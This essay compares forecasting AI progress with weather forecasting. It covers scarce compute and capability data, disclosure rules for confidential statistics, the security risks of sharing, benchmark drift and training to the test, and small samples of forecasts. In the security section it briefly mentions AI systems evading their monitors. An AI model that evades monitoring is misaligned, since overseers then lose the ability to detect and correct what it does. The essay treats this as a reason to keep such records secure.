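Processing is the closest match, but it can only combine the data that exist. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026 and found training compute estimates for 43, METR time horizons for 26, and both for only seven. A forecaster who wants to know how capability changes with training compute therefore has seven data points. Weather forecasters would be in a similar position if half the world's balloons measured only wind and the other half only temperature.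 Another selection of systems would give different numbers, but the small overlap has a general cause. METR mostly tests closed models, whose developers tend to keep training compute secret.

METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in Costa's record. Forecasters can spot a faulty barometer by comparing its readings with those from neighbouring stations, but an error in METR's tasks could affect most of the record at once. Sarma and colleagues contrast this young field with weather forecasting, where national agencies and competing research groups have refined their models for decades. They think the field is more like early climate projection.

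### What a company loses by sharing

A weather service gives up little when it shares its readings, and in return receives observations from places it cannot observe itself. AI companies could also exchange data, but the leader would give away more than it received, because its rivals would learn which methods worked. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence.

The risk of sharing data varies widely with the type of data. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results and staff surveys as low in sensitivity, capital's share of research spending as moderate, and the distribution of computing power as high. Weather services also feared competitors, and those fears nearly ended free exchange before Resolution 40 settled what members had to share. But their competitors mostly wanted to sell forecasts, while an AI company's competitors could use its data to build a better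 model.

### How economic statistics protect firms

Governments already collect commercial secrets from competing firms. In an economic census, the law requires firms to report figures such as sales and payroll, and the statistical office to protect them. The US rule forbids any publication from which a reader could identify a particular business's data (Wang, 2015). Forecasters and investors see only totals for an industry or region.

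A published total can still reveal one firm's data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure* explains that the bureau withholds a figure if very few firms contributed to it or if one or two dominate it. It may also have to withhold other figures, because readers could otherwise recover the missing one by subtraction. For example, if only one leading AI company were based outside the United States, and an office published the total computing power of all the leading companies and a separate total for the American ones, readers could subtract to find that company's figure.

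One test for a risky total is the p-percent rule. Let $T$ be the total, $L$ the largest firm's figure and $S$ the second largest. The second-largest firm can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves $T - S$ as an upper limit for its main rival. The office withholds the total if this limit is too close to the truth:

$$T - S - L < \frac{p}{100}\,L$$

Take three invented groups of AI companies, each with a total of 100 units of research computing:

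| Companies' figures | Second-largest company's estimate of the largest | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 70 | 75% |
| 50, 45, 5 | 55 | 10% |
| 55, 45 | 55 | 0% |

If the office set $p$ at 15, it could publish only the first total. Adding fifty tiny start-ups to the second group would hardly help, because the rule depends on the smaller firms' total computing rather than their number. Rivals can also use satellite images and chip sales to improve their estimates, so the office might need a stricter limit than it would for an industry such as baking.

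Agencies have set different rules for when they can publish a total. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a US government paper, quotes one agency's policy of publishing a total only if it has at least three respondents and none of them accounts for 60 per cent or more. That policy would allow the second total in the table. It also allows a total that one respondent dominates if that respondent gives written permission.

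With only a handful of companies, a statistical office would need to publish less precise figures:

- **Ranges.** It could report that AI companies spend 40 to 60 per cent of their computing power on research.
- **Growth rates.** If the total grew by 60 per cent and one company grew by 20 per cent, that company would know that the others had grown faster. It could not calculate how much faster without knowing its share of the total.
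- **Delay.** Figures a year old would help a rival less but would still let forecasters score old predictions and fit trends.
- **Counts.** The office could report that three of five companies have passed some threshold, though an answer of none or all five would reveal every company's position.

Adding random noise is another option. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes multiplying each firm's figures by its own random factor, which changes many published totals by a few percentage points at most. But PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* reports that the US Commerce Department banned noise from its statistics on 4 June 2026. According to EIG's *a new threat to economic data*, the department now prefers less detailed figures and lets agencies withhold data only as a last resort. For AI, this could mean combining the leading companies' figures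 with those of the rest of the software industry, which would make the result nearly useless to forecasters.

Confidential reporting also requires a way to check the reports. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much of its research AI does, for fear that the government would intervene. Companies may also define the same activity differently. Spending is probably the best place to start, because companies already record research costs for tax purposes and tax law has standard definitions.

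Even accurate industry totals would not fill the gap that Costa found, because a forecaster needs figures for both computing power and capability for the same model to relate the two. Statistical offices handle similar problems by letting approved researchers analyse individual firms' records in secure facilities and checking the results before release. An AI statistics office could do the same and publish the estimated relationship without the underlying figures. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which companies would share internal data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium.

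### The security case against wider sharing

Some information would be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if companies were willing to share it. A list of what a company's AI agents may do without human approval could show an intruder where to attack. A detailed account of how an AI system evaded its monitors would reveal the weaknesses it exploited. Chan and colleagues rate both types of information as moderately to highly sensitive. An office that held such records from every leading company would also be a more attractive target for spies than any single company.

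Governments may regard the pace of progress as a secret too. If official figures showed that American companies were suddenly improving their AI twice as fast, a rival government would learn that some new method worked and might speed up its own programme. Weather data have had military value as well, and nearly all international exchange stopped during both world wars.

But secrecy also creates security risks. A government can prepare for a dangerous capability only if someone detects it early, and Sarma and colleagues argue that early detection requires trusted access to models before release. If only one agency sees the results, nobody outside it can catch its mistakes.

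Security is therefore a strong reason not to publish research methods, agents' permissions or the details of dangerous tests, but a weak reason not to publish last year's total computing power in broad ranges. Security concerns also make a worldwide exchange like the WMO's unlikely any time soon. Allies are more likely to share confidential results with each other, for example within the institutes' network.

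### A test score is not a temperature

Thermometers in Nairobi and Oslo measure the same physical quantity, but AI capability has no comparable definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, called evaluating overall progress perhaps the most important and most challenging question in the field.

A model's score depends on how evaluators run a test, and a new version of the test can change the trend. Costa compared results for seven systems that METR measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test, and found that the gaps between systems were about 1.2 times as wide on a logarithmic scale in the new version. Two systems that were three doublings apart in the old version (a factor of 8) would be about 3.6 doublings apart in the new one (a factor of 12). A time horizon that doubled every seven months under the old version would seem to double every 5.8 months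 under the new one, although the systems were the same.

With so few systems, the true stretch could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10 per cent would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

Governments measure inflation every month, although it is not a physical quantity either. Statisticians choose which goods to price and update the list as people's habits change. The index remains useful because they follow published rules and link the old list to the new one when they switch. AI evaluators could link their tests similarly by running the same set of models on every new version of a test. Costa recommends using open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so the set would stay available for years.

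Weather forecasters also rely on conventions once they move beyond raw readings, and ECMWF warns that different scores can give "divergent impressions of forecast quality". But forecasters don't try to reduce the weather to a single number, and AI ability is just as uneven as the weather. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields could be close to general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on the other 20 per cent. That is a good reason to distrust any single capability number, but separate measurements of coding, research and other work would still be worth sharing.

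### Developers can train for the test

Publishing a benchmark score may lead a company to train its next model for that benchmark, and the score can then rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Temperature readings don't have this problem, because publishing them does not change the temperature.

Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that scores have become less reliable in this way. In one experiment, researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training. In 2025 Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard. The model it released to the public was substantially different.

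Evaluators can keep their questions secret, as METR does with most of its tasks, or write new ones every month. They can also test work that people want done. If a company trains its models to complete freelance projects to clients' satisfaction, a higher score at least means that the models can do more of those projects, though they may not have improved at anything else. No precaution removes the problem completely, so evaluators will have to replace AI tests more often than meteorologists replace thermometers.

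Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and chipmakers then used it to plan their research. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly speed up that progress by attracting money and researchers. Forecasters can partly allow for this by making conditional predictions, such as the benchmark scores they expect if investment doubles, and grading only those whose conditions are met.

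### Four forecasts a year

A weather centre that issues a forecast twice a day can score 730 of them a year. Suppose an AI forecaster has only four predictions to score in that time. If individual scores typically vary by $s$ points, the uncertainty in the average of $n$ independent scores is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s$ is 20 points, the AI forecaster's average is uncertain by 10 points and the weather centre's by 0.7. The AI forecaster would need more than 180 years to collect 730 scores.

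This exaggerates the difference, because successive weather forecasts are not independent. A pattern that is hard to predict on Monday is often still there on Tuesday. Suppose the scores of neighbouring forecasts have a correlation $r$ of 0.75, which fades steadily with time. The 730 forecasts are then worth about $730 \times (1-r)/(1+r)$, or 104, independent ones. AI predictions may overlap as well, since one general advance can decide several questions at once. If every pair of the four has a correlation of 0.5, they are worth $4/(1 + 3 \times 0.5)$, or 1.6, independent ones:

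| Forecasts scored in a year | Equivalent independent forecasts | Uncertainty in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 730 weather forecasts, if independent | 730 | 0.7 points |
| 730 weather forecasts, with overlap | 104 | 2.0 points |
| 4 AI forecasts, if independent | 4 | 10 points |
| 4 AI forecasts, with overlap | 1.6 | 16 points |

Even with overlap, a weather centre could detect within a year that it was 5 points better than a simple reference, but the AI forecaster could not.

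Asking more questions about the near future, such as benchmark scores or chip sales in three months' time, would help only up to a point. A tournament could easily ask 400 a year. But if every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.05, those 400 would be worth only 19 independent ones, and no number of extra questions that year could raise the figure above 20. The field also needs results from more years, and extra funding can't make those arrive sooner.

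Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges. Sarma and colleagues note that someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting when AI will match people in general. Weather centres avoid this problem by scoring their ten-day forecasts separately, every day. Even so, when ECMWF's scores stopped rising around 2011, it had to interpret the three-year pause by comparing it with the trend since 2001.

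For questions about the next few decades, climate may be a better comparison than weather. In an article for CEPA, a policy research centre, Nicklas Berild Lundblad of DeepMind proposes a long-term AI observatory. It would describe what the world might look like at different levels of job displacement or AI autonomy, as climate reports do for one, two or three degrees of warming. Governments could use these scenarios to prepare without knowing when those levels would be reached, but the observatory's scenarios would not provide forecasts that could be scored against what happened.

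### Data without a good theory

More measurements may not improve AI forecasts if nobody understands what drives progress. Weather forecasters knew the basic equations long before they had global observations, and better models contributed more than new observations to the gains at ECMWF after 1980. AI forecasters have no comparable equations. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. They suggest that settling some of these disputes may require a new way of thinking about intelligence, rather than more data alone.

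Chan and colleagues give one reason why a smooth series could mislead. AI might do almost all of a company's research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limited the pace. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, raising AI's share from 50 to 54 per cent would increase the speed of research from 2 to about 2.2 times the original, while raising it from 95 to 99 per cent would increase the speed from 20 to 100 times. A forecaster who extended the early trend would miss the jump, even with accurate data.

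Still, researchers need data to find out which theory is wrong. Meteorologists improved their models partly by comparing forecasts with observations, and machine-learned weather models were competitive without being given the equations. But those models learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas Costa found seven AI systems with both of the most useful figures. AI companies also keep changing how they build their models, while the physics of the atmosphere has not changed since 1979.

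Experiments could help more than a longer record of commercial releases. Costa points to Pythia, a set of models that researchers trained on the same data in the same order, saving many intermediate versions. Because the data and their order stayed fixed, other researchers could study how abilities develop during training. A jointly funded programme could run larger experiments, varying computing power, data and training methods one at a time. It would not need any company's secrets, but its models would probably be much smaller than the best commercial ones, so the results might not apply to those larger models.

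Governments could also pay several independent teams to build forecasting models from the same public data. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results.

### Laboratory data or data on adoption

All these measurements concern what AI can do, but many people mainly want to know how it will affect them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities will. Medicine is one of its examples. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to one year, patients would get the drug after nine years instead of twelve. A forecaster with perfect data from AI laboratories but no information on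 clinical trials could expect a much larger change.

If they are right, forecasters of AI's economic effects should prioritize data on adoption. They would need to know which tasks workers hand to AI, how much time it saves, and where regulation or old procedures slow its use. Governments could collect these data more easily than AI companies' secrets, since little of the information would help a rival build a better model. Thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms use AI, so a statistical office could publish fairly detailed totals without exposing any of them.

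Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they do not conclude that laboratory data are unimportant. They plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. If later agents succeeded, progress could speed up inside a few companies long before it appeared in employment or productivity figures.

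Some effects of AI also need little adoption. A hospital may take years to change how it works, but a single criminal group could use a model's new hacking ability on the day of its release. Forecasts of cyberattacks therefore depend more on early test results, while forecasts of employment depend more on surveys of employers.
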